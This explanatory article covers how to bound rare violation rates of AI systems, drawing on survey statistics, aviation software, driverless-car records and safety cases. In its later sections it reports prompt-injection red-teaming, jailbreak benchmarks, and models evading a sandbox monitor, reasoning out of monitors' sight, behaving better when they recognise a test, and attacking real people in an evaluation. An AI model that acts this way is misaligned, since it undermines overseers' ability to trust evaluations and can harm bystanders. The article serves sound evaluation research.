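The upper bound of 0.30% on the assistant's violation rate holds only if the 1,000 answers were independent, the judge caught every violation, the test questions resembled the public's, and the assistant behaves the same in tests as in use. Testers can calculate a correction for repeated prompts, which make the answers less independent, and for violations the judge misses. They can only partly correct for unrepresentative questions, and they can hardly correct at all for attackers who try to cause violations or for an assistant that behaves differently when it recognises a test.

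### Ten answers to one prompt

The assistant's ten answers to each question tend to be good or bad together, because the cause of a forbidden answer often lies in the question. Suppose the assistant handles 3% of the public's questions badly and gives a forbidden answer to those half the time. Its violation rate is then 1.5%, fifteen times its limit. A test with 1,000 different questions would find no forbidden answers about once in 3.7 million attempts. A test with 100 questions and ten answers to each would find none about once in 21 attempts, because it finds none whenever its sample contains no badly handled questions.

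Survey statisticians meet the same problem when they interview several people in one household. They measure it with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

Here *m* is the number of answers per prompt and *ρ* is the correlation between answers to the same prompt, which is 0 if the answers are independent and 1 if all the answers to a prompt are alike. Dividing the total number of answers by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent tests that would provide as much information. For the assistant, a correlation of 0.5 gives a design effect of 5.5.

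| Correlation (*ρ*) | Effective sample size | Upper bound (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 526 | 0.57% |
| 0.5 | 182 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 100 | 3.0% |

Statisticians developed the formula for use in estimating averages. When a test finds no violations, the formula gives roughly the worst case for a given correlation. If the prompts range continuously from ones that almost never fail to ones that nearly always do, a correlation of 0.5 can leave an effective sample of about 290 and a bound of 1.0%, which is still ten times the limit.

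The company can't tell from its own test which row applies. Testers estimate *ρ* from how violations cluster. Thirty violations spread over thirty prompts suggest a low correlation, while thirty violations on three prompts suggest a high one. A test with no violations looks the same whether *ρ* is 0 or 1. The estimate divides the variation between prompts by the total variation, and both are zero, so it is undefined.

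The company therefore has to get *ρ* from another source. It could use the value from an earlier version that did commit violations, though later repairs may have changed the pattern. It could also have the judge score how close each answer comes to breaking the rule and calculate the correlation of those scores, which vary even when no answer breaks it. However, near misses may not cluster the way violations do. The cautious choice is to assume *ρ* = 1 and claim only what 100 prompts can support. This value is correct for an assistant whose settings make it give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt.

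Collecting more answers to the same prompts would not be enough to support the claim. As *m* grows, the effective sample size approaches the number of prompts divided by *ρ*, so with 100 prompts and a correlation of 0.5 it can never exceed 200. Even a million answers would leave the bound at about 1.5%. To support the 0.1% limit at that correlation, the company needs either 2,995 prompts with one answer each or about 1,650 prompts with ten answers each. The second option takes more than five times as many answers, but it may be cheaper if experts have to write every prompt. The prompts also need to differ from one another, because the effective number of prompts in a hundred rewordings of five basic questions is closer to five than to a hundred.

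### Violations that the judge misses

A judge that catches only a share *s* of violations records them at a rate of *s* × *p*, and a clean test puts an upper bound on that product. The bound on the violation rate itself is therefore:

corrected upper bound = upper bound / *s*

A judge that catches half of all violations doubles the assistant's bound from 0.30% to 0.60%.

Some of the most detailed figures on how many violations judges miss come from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. In its "auto mode", a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and risky) replaces the user's approval of each action. The classifier checks actions before they run and a test judge checks them afterwards, but both have to recognise a violation. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers doing programming work. Partway through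 each session, the research vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The classifier blocked 89% of these commands and the testers blocked 13.6%. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in the session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

Apollo Research, a British company that tests AI systems, inserted synthetic attacks into recordings of real programming sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. According to *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent study of auto mode, Anthropic has reported that the classifier missed 17% of the actions it should have stopped in real traffic.

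| Judge and material | Share caught | The assistant's 0.30% bound becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier, synthetic attacks, after strengthening | 93% | 0.32% |
| Classifier, planted commands | 89% | 0.34% |
| Classifier, real traffic | 83% | 0.36% |
| Paid testers, planted commands | 13.6% | 2.2% |
| Paid testers after 50 or more requests | about 5% | about 6% |

A person whose only job is to judge answers should do much better than the testers, who were busy with other work. But that person would also read many answers with almost nothing to find, and the testers' attention slipped under those same conditions.

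The classifier's results differ partly because the test material differed. Anthropic warns against applying the 7% figure to real traffic, since Apollo designed its attacks to find weak points. *Measuring the Permission Gate* used tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope was not, and found a miss rate significantly higher than the reported 17%. Much of the difference came from changes to files, which the classifier did not check. For a kind of violation that a judge never examines, *s* is zero and the formula gives no bound, but an average *s* hides this.

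The share of violations caught also depends on the system being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), warns that several of the properties that let monitors catch AI agents are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, describes an experiment in which models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach. The monitor had access to the models' actions but not their written reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor therefore caught at most 55% of its successful escapes. These figures exclude the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, and the institute tested a pre-release version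 with its safeguards off. Even so, a company would be unwise to assume that the *s* it measured for its judge on last year's model still holds for this year's.

A company can measure *s* by planting known violations among the answers. If its judge catches 45 of 50, the best estimate is 90%, but the result is compatible with a share as low as 80%. The cautious correction uses the lower figure, which raises the assistant's bound to 0.37%. Each of the two bounds has a 5% chance of error, so the combined claim holds with only 90% confidence unless the company calculates both more strictly. The planted violations must also be as hard to spot as real ones, because almost any judge would catch blatant recipes, and the estimate of *s* would then be too high.

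Rereading a random sample of the approved answers is of limited help. If experts check 200 of the assistant's 1,000 answers and find no violations, this amounts to a clean test of 200 answers with a better judge, which supports a bound no tighter than 1.5%. Adding a second judge helps if it catches violations that the first one misses. In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught only six (5%) of the 116 commands that the classifier missed, compared with 15% of the commands that it caught. Together they would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, hardly more than the classifier alone.

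When a test isn't clean, testers must allow for false alarms as well. If the judge wrongly flags a share *f* of the acceptable answers, the estimated violation rate is:

*p* = (recorded rate − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

When violations are rare, this correction is very sensitive to small errors in the judge's false-alarm rate. Suppose a judge that catches 90% of violations flags 12 of 10,000 answers. The estimated violation rate is 0.02% if the false-alarm rate is 0.1%, but 0.08% if it is 0.05%, and few companies know their judge's false-alarm rate that precisely. It is easier to have people read the 12 flagged answers and discard the false alarms. A test with no recorded violations doesn't need this review, because false alarms can only add to the count.

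### Questions unlike the public's

Even with independent answers and a perfect judge, the measured rate is wrong if the mix of test questions differs from the mix in actual use. Wiesbrock illustrates this with software that tells cats from dogs, recognising 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. The developer has promised 90% accuracy in Germany. One tester uses 900 cats and 100 dogs and measures 94%. Another uses 100 cats and 900 dogs and measures 86%. Both count correctly, but the first would pass the software and the second would fail it. Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, and in those proportions the accuracy is 90.7%.

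Either tester could have reached that figure by reweighting, which means measuring the rate for each kind of input and averaging the rates according to each kind's share of real use:

*p* = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + …

Each *w* is a share of real use and each *p* is the violation rate for that kind of input. With a clean test, every measured rate is zero, so the weighted average is zero whatever the weights are. The company might conclude that the proportions don't matter, but they affect the upper bound. For a clean test with independent answers, it is approximately:

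upper bound ≈ 3 × the largest value of (share of real use / number of tests)

Suppose half of the assistant's users write in languages other than English, but only 100 of the 1,000 test answers were in those languages. Leaving aside the repeated prompts, the bound is 3 × 0.5/100, or 1.5%. The 900 English answers don't lower it, because all the violations might be in the other languages. When the test has the same proportions as real use, the formula reduces to the rule of three.

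The calculated bound doesn't account for kinds of input that nobody tested. If 1% of real questions come with a photograph and the test had no photographs, the assistant could fail on every one of them, and those failures alone would make its violation rate 1%. Weighting the test results to match real use can't rule this out, because the test measured no failure rate for questions with photographs. If the limit is 0.1%, failures on an untested kind of input that makes up one use in 1,000 can be enough to reach it.

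Reweighting also requires knowing the proportions. Wiesbrock's method starts from an ontology, a structured list of everything the system might meet, which for a driverless train includes the weather, the track, the signals and the people nearby. The modeller states how common each feature is and how the features depend on one another (for example, it is warmer in summer than in winter). Algorithms then calculate the probability of each combination, and testers draw their cases in those proportions. Wiesbrock criticises the older practice of picking a small set of cases that covers as many combinations as possible, because it ignores how often each combination occurs.

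It is hard to list what people might type into a chat assistant, and harder to estimate how often they will type it. If the company has an earlier product, it can sample conversations from that product, subject to users' privacy. The sample will go out of date as new users arrive and existing ones find new uses. Each category of prompt must also be reasonably uniform. If "medical questions" covers both headaches and lethal doses, weighting the category correctly will not reveal that the test included only questions about headaches.

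### People who search for failures

A random sample of questions measures how often people run into a failure without looking for one. Suppose that only one ordinary question in ten million leads the assistant to give a forbidden answer. At a billion answers a year, that is 100 violations, a rate of 0.00001%. Then somebody finds a wording that always gets a forbidden answer and posts it online, and people use it two million times in a year. The violation rate is now 0.2%, twice the limit, although the assistant hasn't changed since it passed. Kaur makes the general point that a measured rate always depends on how the testers tried to elicit harm as well as on the model.

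MLCommons measures part of this difference with a version of AILuminate that adds jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the results for version 0.5. Most systems scored "Good" or "Very Good" under normal conditions, but nearly every system's score fell under jailbreak attempts, in some cases by a full grade or more. Because the benchmark was still in beta, MLCommons identified the systems only by number, so buyers could not look up a particular product's score. The benchmark contains only attacks that already existed when the testers ran it, so newer attacks could lower scores further.

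Anthropic had its auto mode tested this way by an outside company, Trajectory Labs. The attacks were prompt injections, which are instructions planted in material an agent reads while working, such as a web page, to make it do something its user didn't ask for. Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios ten times each and kept them hidden from Anthropic. A successful attack would have meant, for example, stolen data or financial fraud. Anthropic reports that none of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

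The test has almost the same design as the invented assistant's test. The upper bound on each model's violation rate is 0.4% if the ten runs of a scenario were independent, 2.3% if they had a correlation of 0.5, and 4.1% if they always had the same result.

Even the highest of those figures covers only attacks like the ones in the test. Trajectory Labs had tuned those attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model that was not tested. Anthropic points out that every tested model therefore faced unfamiliar attacks, which makes the comparison between models fairer. But the attacks are also weaker than ones tuned to the current models, which anyone with a subscription can study. The test attacks still succeeded 5.83% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex programming agent's automatic review mode.

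The result is even weaker evidence of how much protection auto mode adds. With permission checks switched off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. At that rate, 720 independent attempts would all fail about half the time. Most of the protection in this test evidently came from the models, and no attacks could easily have succeeded even if the classifier did nothing. However, the test may have understated the product's safety, because Trajectory Labs used its own browser connection, which lacked the safeguards in Anthropic's browser extension.

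According to *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, a security researcher reported in August 2026 that an attack on Opus 5 in auto mode succeeded in most of a small number of attempts. This does not contradict the earlier result, because Trajectory Labs measured how often a fixed collection of attacks worked, while the researcher showed that at least one attack outside that collection worked often.

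Testers can include the attacker's search for a working prompt in the test by hiring people to attack the system and counting attackers instead of prompts. If ten teams of comparable skill each spend a week on it independently and none succeeds, the upper bound on the share of such teams that would succeed is 26%. This is much higher than 0.4%, but it measures what a possible victim would want to know. Getting the bound below 1% would take about 300 unsuccessful teams, and it still wouldn't apply to attackers with more skill or more time.

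### Tests that the system recognises

A system can also pass a test because something in the test reveals that it is a test. In 96% of runs in one of the UK AI Security Institute's pre-release evaluations, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, 凤凰网科技 reports. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

A model can suspect that it is being tested without changing its behaviour. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this suspicion "evaluation awareness" and uses "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same whether or not the model believes it is in a test. If a system is fully invariant, the upper bound holds even when the system suspects a test. At the other extreme, suppose the invented assistant suspected a test in 96% of its 1,000 answers and never broke the rule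 in those answers. Only the other 40 answers would then be evidence about its behaviour in public, and the upper bound would rise from 0.30% to 7.2%. Knowing how often the assistant suspects a test isn't enough to determine where the bound belongs between those two figures.

Anthropic has looked for evidence that suspecting a test affects what its models do. It used tools that read a model's internal states and had a judge score each transcript from an automated audit. A score of 6 or more out of 10 meant that the model internally treated the situation as a test and that this was connected to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates the direction or size of the change in behaviour. The objection is fair, because the choice might be a refusal to do something harmful or only a remark that the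 scenario looks artificial.

Experiments that change only the model's belief about whether it is being tested are more informative. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) took a task on which Anthropic's models often cheat and added one line at the start of the prompt, telling the model that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. If Fable 5.2's ratio held for the invented assistant, a bound of 0.30% in a recognised test would correspond to about 1.5% in public use.

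peralice calls the work, done in a couple of days, very tentative. The added line also tells the model outright that somebody is measuring its behaviour, which a model might take as a hint to behave well. The experiment therefore shows what happens when a model is told about a test, and a suspicion that the model forms by itself may have a smaller effect.

Researchers have also weakened models' suspicion that they are being tested by altering their internal activity, a method called steering. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its stated awareness of tests. The model then became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) cites other work from 2025 in which similar interventions moved a model's outputs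 towards those it gives in ordinary use. Steering can disturb more than the belief it targets, so part of the change may have another cause. Still, results from both steering and the quite different method of adding a line to the prompt suggest that some models behave better when they think they are in a test.

Counting only the times a model writes that it suspects a test can miss many of the cases where it does. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found extremely few written suspicions in its own tests but considers it likely that models were sometimes aware without writing so. Models can now do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down. 凤凰网科技 reports that GPT-6 Astra, with no written working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes. OpenAI found that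 its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was watching. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe".

A model that believes it is only being tested doesn't always behave better. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK institute, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations and found that the model often concluded, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions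 a simulation. A company that discarded such violations as artefacts of the test would lose some of its best warnings.

Newer models have behaved better than Mythos 5. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the UK institute disagree about whether this is due to better training or to the models' awareness that they were being evaluated. The reason determines whether the improvement will carry over to public use.

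How much further testing could help depends on why a system responds to signs of a test. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes incidental from strategic dependence on these signs. Dependence is incidental when training has fitted the system too closely to features that tests happen to share, such as tidy prompts. This is a version of the problem of unrepresentative questions, and more varied and realistic tests should reduce it. A strategically dependent system uses the signs to pursue one objective in tests and another elsewhere. It can give the same results as a safe system on any finite set of tests that it recognises, so collecting more answers without violations doesn't help to tell the two apart.

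Kaur reaches a similar conclusion from information theory. If a model classifies its situation as a test once and follows a single policy throughout, testers can learn no more from all its answers together than they could from the policy itself. In design-effect terms, the entire test is one cluster. In the worst case, the effective sample size is 1 however many answers the testers collect, and the upper bound on the violation rate from one clean result is 95%.

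*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that an outside evaluator declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often that the evaluator considered its own results unreliable. The invented assistant's company could try peralice's comparison and ask its questions both with and without a line announcing a test. But if the assistant commits no violations either way, the company learns nothing about the line's effect. It would have to make the comparison with a rule that the assistant breaks more often, and then assume that the effect is the same for answers that could get somebody hurt.

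## Supporting limits too small to test directly

The assistant's company could collect 3,000 clean answers in an afternoon, but some limits are so low that nobody can test for long enough to support them. Engineers met this problem when computers took over critical tasks in aircraft, where the usual limit is one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. That limit formally excluded software faults, an exemption that Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered unreasonable. They asked what a stretch of failure-free running is worth to an observer who starts with no opinion about a program's reliability. If the program has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is:

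*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so after 1,000 failure-free hours, the observer can expect only an even chance of another 1,000. To have an even chance of a billion failure-free hours, the observer must first watch a billion, which takes about 114,000 years. The limit is still sensible. At one failure per billion hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

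Testing many copies at once saves time but can still take too long. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli consider a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. If the system failed at exactly that rate, the first failure would take 1.1 million years to appear on average with one copy under test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They thought cost would rarely allow testing more than ten copies.

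They also found that the wait falls to about 16 months if a system receives only one input a day in service and testers can run each input in a tenth of a second. A chat assistant is closer to this case than to an aircraft, because a company can run thousands of copies cheaply and in parallel. The bottleneck in testing it is judging the answers, and a limit of one in a billion would require three billion judgements.

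Fixing each fault as it appears doesn't solve the problem either. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose developers repaired it after every failure. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, the estimated time to the next failure grew 3.6-fold, but the total testing time grew nearly twelvefold. Faults that cause frequent failures show up first, so the remaining ones cause failures rarely and each repair improves the program less.

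### What 271 million driverless miles settle

Driving is the best-known modern case. In 2013, the United States had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. A 2016 study by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated that driverless cars would need to travel about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. RAND also estimated that showing a rate 20% lower would take about five billion miles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) recounts both results.

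Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. This is almost exactly the distance RAND calculated, but it doesn't establish the death rate. At the 2013 rate, human driving would have led to about three deaths over that distance, and a comparison based on so few deaths is sensitive to each one. RAND's calculation also requires zero deaths, and Waymo's main comparison combines deaths with serious injuries.

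The evidence is much stronger for more common crashes. Waymo compares its record with the number of crashes average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | 3 | Yes |
| Any injury, at an intersection | 404 | 15 | Yes |
| Any injury, involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | Yes |
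| Airbag deployed, front-to-rear | 57 | 34 | Yes |
| Airbag deployed, secondary crash | 30 | 19 | No |
| Airbag deployed, head-on | 13 | 9 | No |

Secondary crashes, which follow an earlier collision, fell by 37%, and front-to-rear crashes fell by 41%. Only the front-to-rear reduction is statistically significant, because it is based on more crashes. A few tens of millions of extra miles might be enough to tell whether the reduction in secondary crashes is due to chance, but testing for a reduction in deaths could take billions of miles.

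The human benchmark excludes freeways, and none of Waymo's cities has much snow, so the figures don't apply to freeways or snowy roads. Injuries per mile may also make the cars look safer than they are. Hubbard's *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026) reports that nearly half of the miles Waymo now drives in California carry no passenger. An empty taxi has no occupant to injure, while a human-driven car always has at least one. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports an independent study of roughly 50 million miles, in which Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. That is still a large reduction, though smaller than the 82% that Waymo reports for crashes with injuries.

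### Starting from limited prior evidence

A clean record can support a lower limit if there was already good reason to think the system safe. But a company can choose a favourable prior, or starting assumption about safety. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to reduce this risk. Assessors state only what they can defend, for example that they are 90% confident that a car's death rate is at most a hundredth of the human rate. The method then uses the prior that fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic answer.

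After a clean test, the most pessimistic prior places all the remaining doubt just above the limit, where a bad system is hardest to distinguish from an acceptable one. The confidence that the system meets its limit is then:

confidence = *θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*₀)ⁿ]

Here *ε* is the ambitious goal, *θ* is the prior confidence that the system meets it, and *n* is the number of miles driven without a death. With 90% prior confidence, a car needs 69 million miles without a death to support the claim that it is no worse than a human driver, about a quarter of RAND's figure. With 10% prior confidence, it needs 476 million. The saving in the first case is less impressive than it looks, because the assessor was already 90% sure and the 69 million miles only raised this to 95%. No number of miles without a death can support a limit below *ε*, because the assessor has stated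 no confidence in any lower rate.

The company behind the invented assistant could use the same approach. If it had good grounds for 90% confidence that the violation rate was at most one in 100,000, then 1,000 independent clean answers would raise the company's confidence in the 0.1% limit to 96%. If the ten answers to each prompt always agreed, the 1,000 answers would count as only 100 and raise that confidence only to 91%.

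The argument therefore depends on how the 90% is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing it on a simple safety subsystem, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, which engineers could build without machine learning and verify by established methods. A developer might instead cite its track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all *n* of its previous uses, an observer with no other information should give the next use a chance of (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2) of succeeding. Eight successes would justify 90%, but the developer would have to know that all eight earlier products met the same goal, which is too strict to test directly.

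By Zhao and colleagues' theorem, a single death would raise the required distance from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. After a death, the most pessimistic prior is one in which a car that met its goal would be almost perfect, so the death is strong evidence that this car didn't meet it.

Software updates also require more testing. Suppose the old version of a car has driven 69 million clean miles. If the assessors are 99% confident that the new version is no more dangerous, it needs about 19 million clean miles of its own. If they are only 80% confident, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the old version needed, because their 90% confidence in the ambitious goal applied only to the old version. Language-model developers update their products often, and few could be 99% confident that retraining had made nothing worse.

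### Testing dangerous conditions more often

Ordinary random testing spends most of its budget on situations in which nothing interesting happens. Importance sampling concentrates on the dangerous situations instead, then corrects for having done so. DNV's *Why rare failures matter for the assurance of embodied AI*, an article from the Norwegian company that certifies ships and industrial equipment, describes the method for robots, drones and vehicles. The testers first train a simple statistical model to predict where safe behaviour turns into failure, and run new tests near that boundary to improve it. They then draw many of their test cases from the region where they expect failures. Finally, they give each result a weight:

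weight = probability of the case in real use / probability of the case in the test

Suppose a car is following another, and the leading car brakes hard at close range in one of every 10,000 real situations. The testers run 2,000 simulations, half of them with hard braking at close range, and see ten crashes, all in that half. Each crash has a weight of about 1/5,000, so the estimated crash rate is 10/5,000 divided by 2,000, or one in a million. Ordinary sampling would have needed about ten million simulations to produce ten crashes.

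DNV reports on two simulated systems, a cruise control that must brake behind another car and a drone that must stay within a range of heights. In both, importance sampling gave less variable estimates and tighter upper bounds than ordinary sampling with the same number of tests. The cruise control suited the method especially well because its failures were concentrated in one small region.

The estimate depends on the testers having found where the failures are. In the invented example, the other 1,000 simulations produced no crashes, but by the rule of three they show only that crashes in ordinary situations occur less than 0.3% of the time, a limit 3,000 times the estimated total crash rate. If an unsuspected fault caused a crash in one of 10,000 ordinary situations, the test would probably have missed it, and the true crash rate would be 100 times the estimate. DNV recommends drawing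 some cases from normal operation in case the statistical model is wrong. This protects against large mistakes, but testers would need to run millions of these cases to rule out a one-in-a-million fault outside the suspected region.

The testers must also know how common each situation is in real use, and their simulator must behave like the real machine. They can estimate distances and speeds for a vehicle from traffic data, but for a chat assistant, the weight given to each situation would be as uncertain as the company's guesses about what users type.

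### Proving part of the input space safe

If testers could prove that nothing goes wrong in ordinary situations, they would need to sample only the other situations. Ray and Thakkar, whose tool combines proof with sampling, calculate how much testing this would save for a limit of one failure in a billion. If the proof leaves a share *w* of real inputs uncovered, and the testers draw every case from that share, they need about 3*w*/*p*₀ tests without a failure to support a limit of *p*₀.

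| Share of real inputs not covered by the proof | Clean tests needed for one in a billion |
|---|---|
| All of them | 3 billion |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in a million | 3,000 |
| 1 in a billion or less | None |

In the third row, 3,000 tests without a failure show that the program fails on at most one in 1,000 of the uncovered inputs. Those inputs make up a millionth of real use, so the overall failure rate is at most one in a billion.

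The calculation assumes that the testers know *w* exactly. If the uncovered inputs are ten times as common as the testers thought, the same 3,000 tests support a limit of only one in 100 million. Ray and Thakkar leave estimated input distributions to future work.

In their experiments, they could evaluate only 126 of 601 small programs from a software verification competition. Most of the others used features that the tool doesn't support, such as pointers, or took too long. The tool found the exact failure rate for 59 of the 126, using an input distribution that the researchers invented because the programs came without one. Nobody has a comparable proof for the free-form answers of a large language model. A company could still build a proved part into an assistant, for example by answering common questions from a fixed list of checked replies. If the list handled 90% of the assistant's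 traffic, supporting a given limit would take a tenth as many tests of the model itself.

In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini raised the deeper objection that a proof applies to a formal description of a program and its surroundings, and that this description may be wrong. Even a perfect proof that a filter blocks every command on a list gives no protection against a dangerous command missing from the list.

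### Extrapolating from the most failure-prone questions

A test that finds no forbidden answers doesn't show how close the assistant came to giving one. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures this using each test question's "elicitation probability", the chance that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. A developer can sometimes calculate this chance without ever seeing the behaviour, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and therefore to any particular forbidden answer. The paper applies extreme-value statistics to the highest of these probabilities to predict how high they will go when the public asks far more questions. Hydrologists use the same branch of statistics to estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of records.

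Suppose that the riskiest of 100 questions has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance of getting a forbidden answer from the assistant, the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 100,000 chance, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. A test that asked all 10,000 questions once would almost certainly find no forbidden answers. But if the pattern continued, the riskiest of 10,000,000 questions would have a 1 in 10 chance of getting one. At 10,000,000 questions a day, the company should then expect one or two forbidden answers daily.

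The forecast depends on the pattern continuing far beyond the questions in the test. The pattern may not continue if the public asks kinds of questions that the test left out or if somebody discovers a new way round the safeguards. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* expresses the hope that, for many risks, past questions will be representative of future ones, and suggests building the test from earlier usage or from a small trial release. It also lists uncertainty estimates and checks of the statistical fit as future improvements. A company can therefore use such a forecast as an early warning, but shouldn't present it as an upper bound with 95% confidence.

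Developers can also search for the question most likely to cause a failure. The search doesn't need a representative sample, but its result depends on the searcher's skill. The two methods make different assumptions, so agreement between them is more reassuring than either result alone.

### Dividing a long task into milestones

When a harm requires an agent to succeed at many steps in a row, testers can support much lower limits by testing the steps separately. If an agent fails at a whole task 40 times, testers can be 97.5% confident only that its chance of success per attempt is below 8.8%. If the 40 failures are instead spread evenly over four milestones, they support a limit of about 0.006% per attempt at the whole task, because the agent must pass all four milestones and the probabilities of passing each one multiply.

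Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use this to get their 1% limit, which holds for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the start, but for only ten if the agent keeps its progress. With resets, a successful run could end at any of 166 points in 169 attempts, and 166 × 0.006% is just under 1%. A computer-assisted calculation extends the 169 attempts to 185. The 40 failures come from a 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini models each failed every unguided attempt at a task called "Implement paper".

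The number of tests needed depends on whether failures reset the agent's progress, and the difference grows as campaigns get longer. To support a limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of success in a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 clean results if failures reset progress and about 16 million if they don't. An agent that can save files or keep control of a rented server probably retains much of its progress, so a developer should have good evidence that failures reset it before relying on the smaller number.

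Multiplying the probabilities is justified only if passing one milestone doesn't make the next one easier than it was in the test. Suppose an agent passes every milestone in one campaign out of ten, because it finds a strategy that works for all of them, and fails every milestone in the other nine. Two milestones tested separately would each show a 10% success rate. Multiplying these rates gives 1% for the whole task, but the true figure is 10%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work which found that milestone-based estimates can understate how often agents complete whole tasks. An agent may also find a route that skips a milestone, in which case failures at that milestone are no evidence that it would fail the task.

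### Evidence gathered after release

The public will use a product far more than any laboratory can test it. Staged release takes advantage of this by offering the product to a few people first and to more only if nothing goes wrong. Suppose the assistant's company wants to support a limit of one in a million and begins with 3,000 independent laboratory answers without a violation. It could release the assistant for 30,000 answers, then 300,000, then three million, stopping at the first violation. If no stage produced a violation, the three million answers in the last stage would support the limit.

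At the start of each stage, the violation rate could be as high as about three divided by the number of answers in the previous stage. The next stage is ten times as large, so it could produce about 30 violations if nobody intervened. If one violation in 1,000 leads to an injury, those 30 carry about a 3% chance of causing one, which a regulator might accept. But the company can't responsibly use a public release to measure how often a violation happens if a single one could help somebody cause a pandemic.

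The harm from exposure also depends on what the product replaces. If driverless cars are exactly as safe as human drivers and replace their journeys, driving 275 million miles to prove it causes no extra deaths, because about three people would have died either way. A new chat assistant, however, may create risks that nobody faced before.

The company has to notice violations quickly for this to work. People couldn't read the three million answers of the last stage in time, so a software judge would check most of them, and it would miss some violations. The company may learn of injuries months later or never. The first users may also be more careful than later ones, and attackers have little reason to study a product that few people use.

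Monitoring can sometimes give a warning before the first violation. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* proposes tracking the highest elicitation probability among the public's questions and using it to estimate how much longer a release can continue at low risk. Because the forecast uses current questions, it is less vulnerable to changes in what people ask. But a long record of good service can end abruptly. Littlewood and Strigini recall that the Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage on 15 January 1990.

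### Putting the evidence together in a safety case

None of these methods is sufficient alone for the lowest limits, so developers combine them in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Waymo argues in a safety case that a version is "safe enough" before releasing it, then uses crash statistics to check whether its process for making that judgement works. This is sensible because a version's crash statistics are only available after its release. DNV likewise treats a statistical bound as conditional evidence that belongs in a wider argument, where others can examine and challenge its assumptions.

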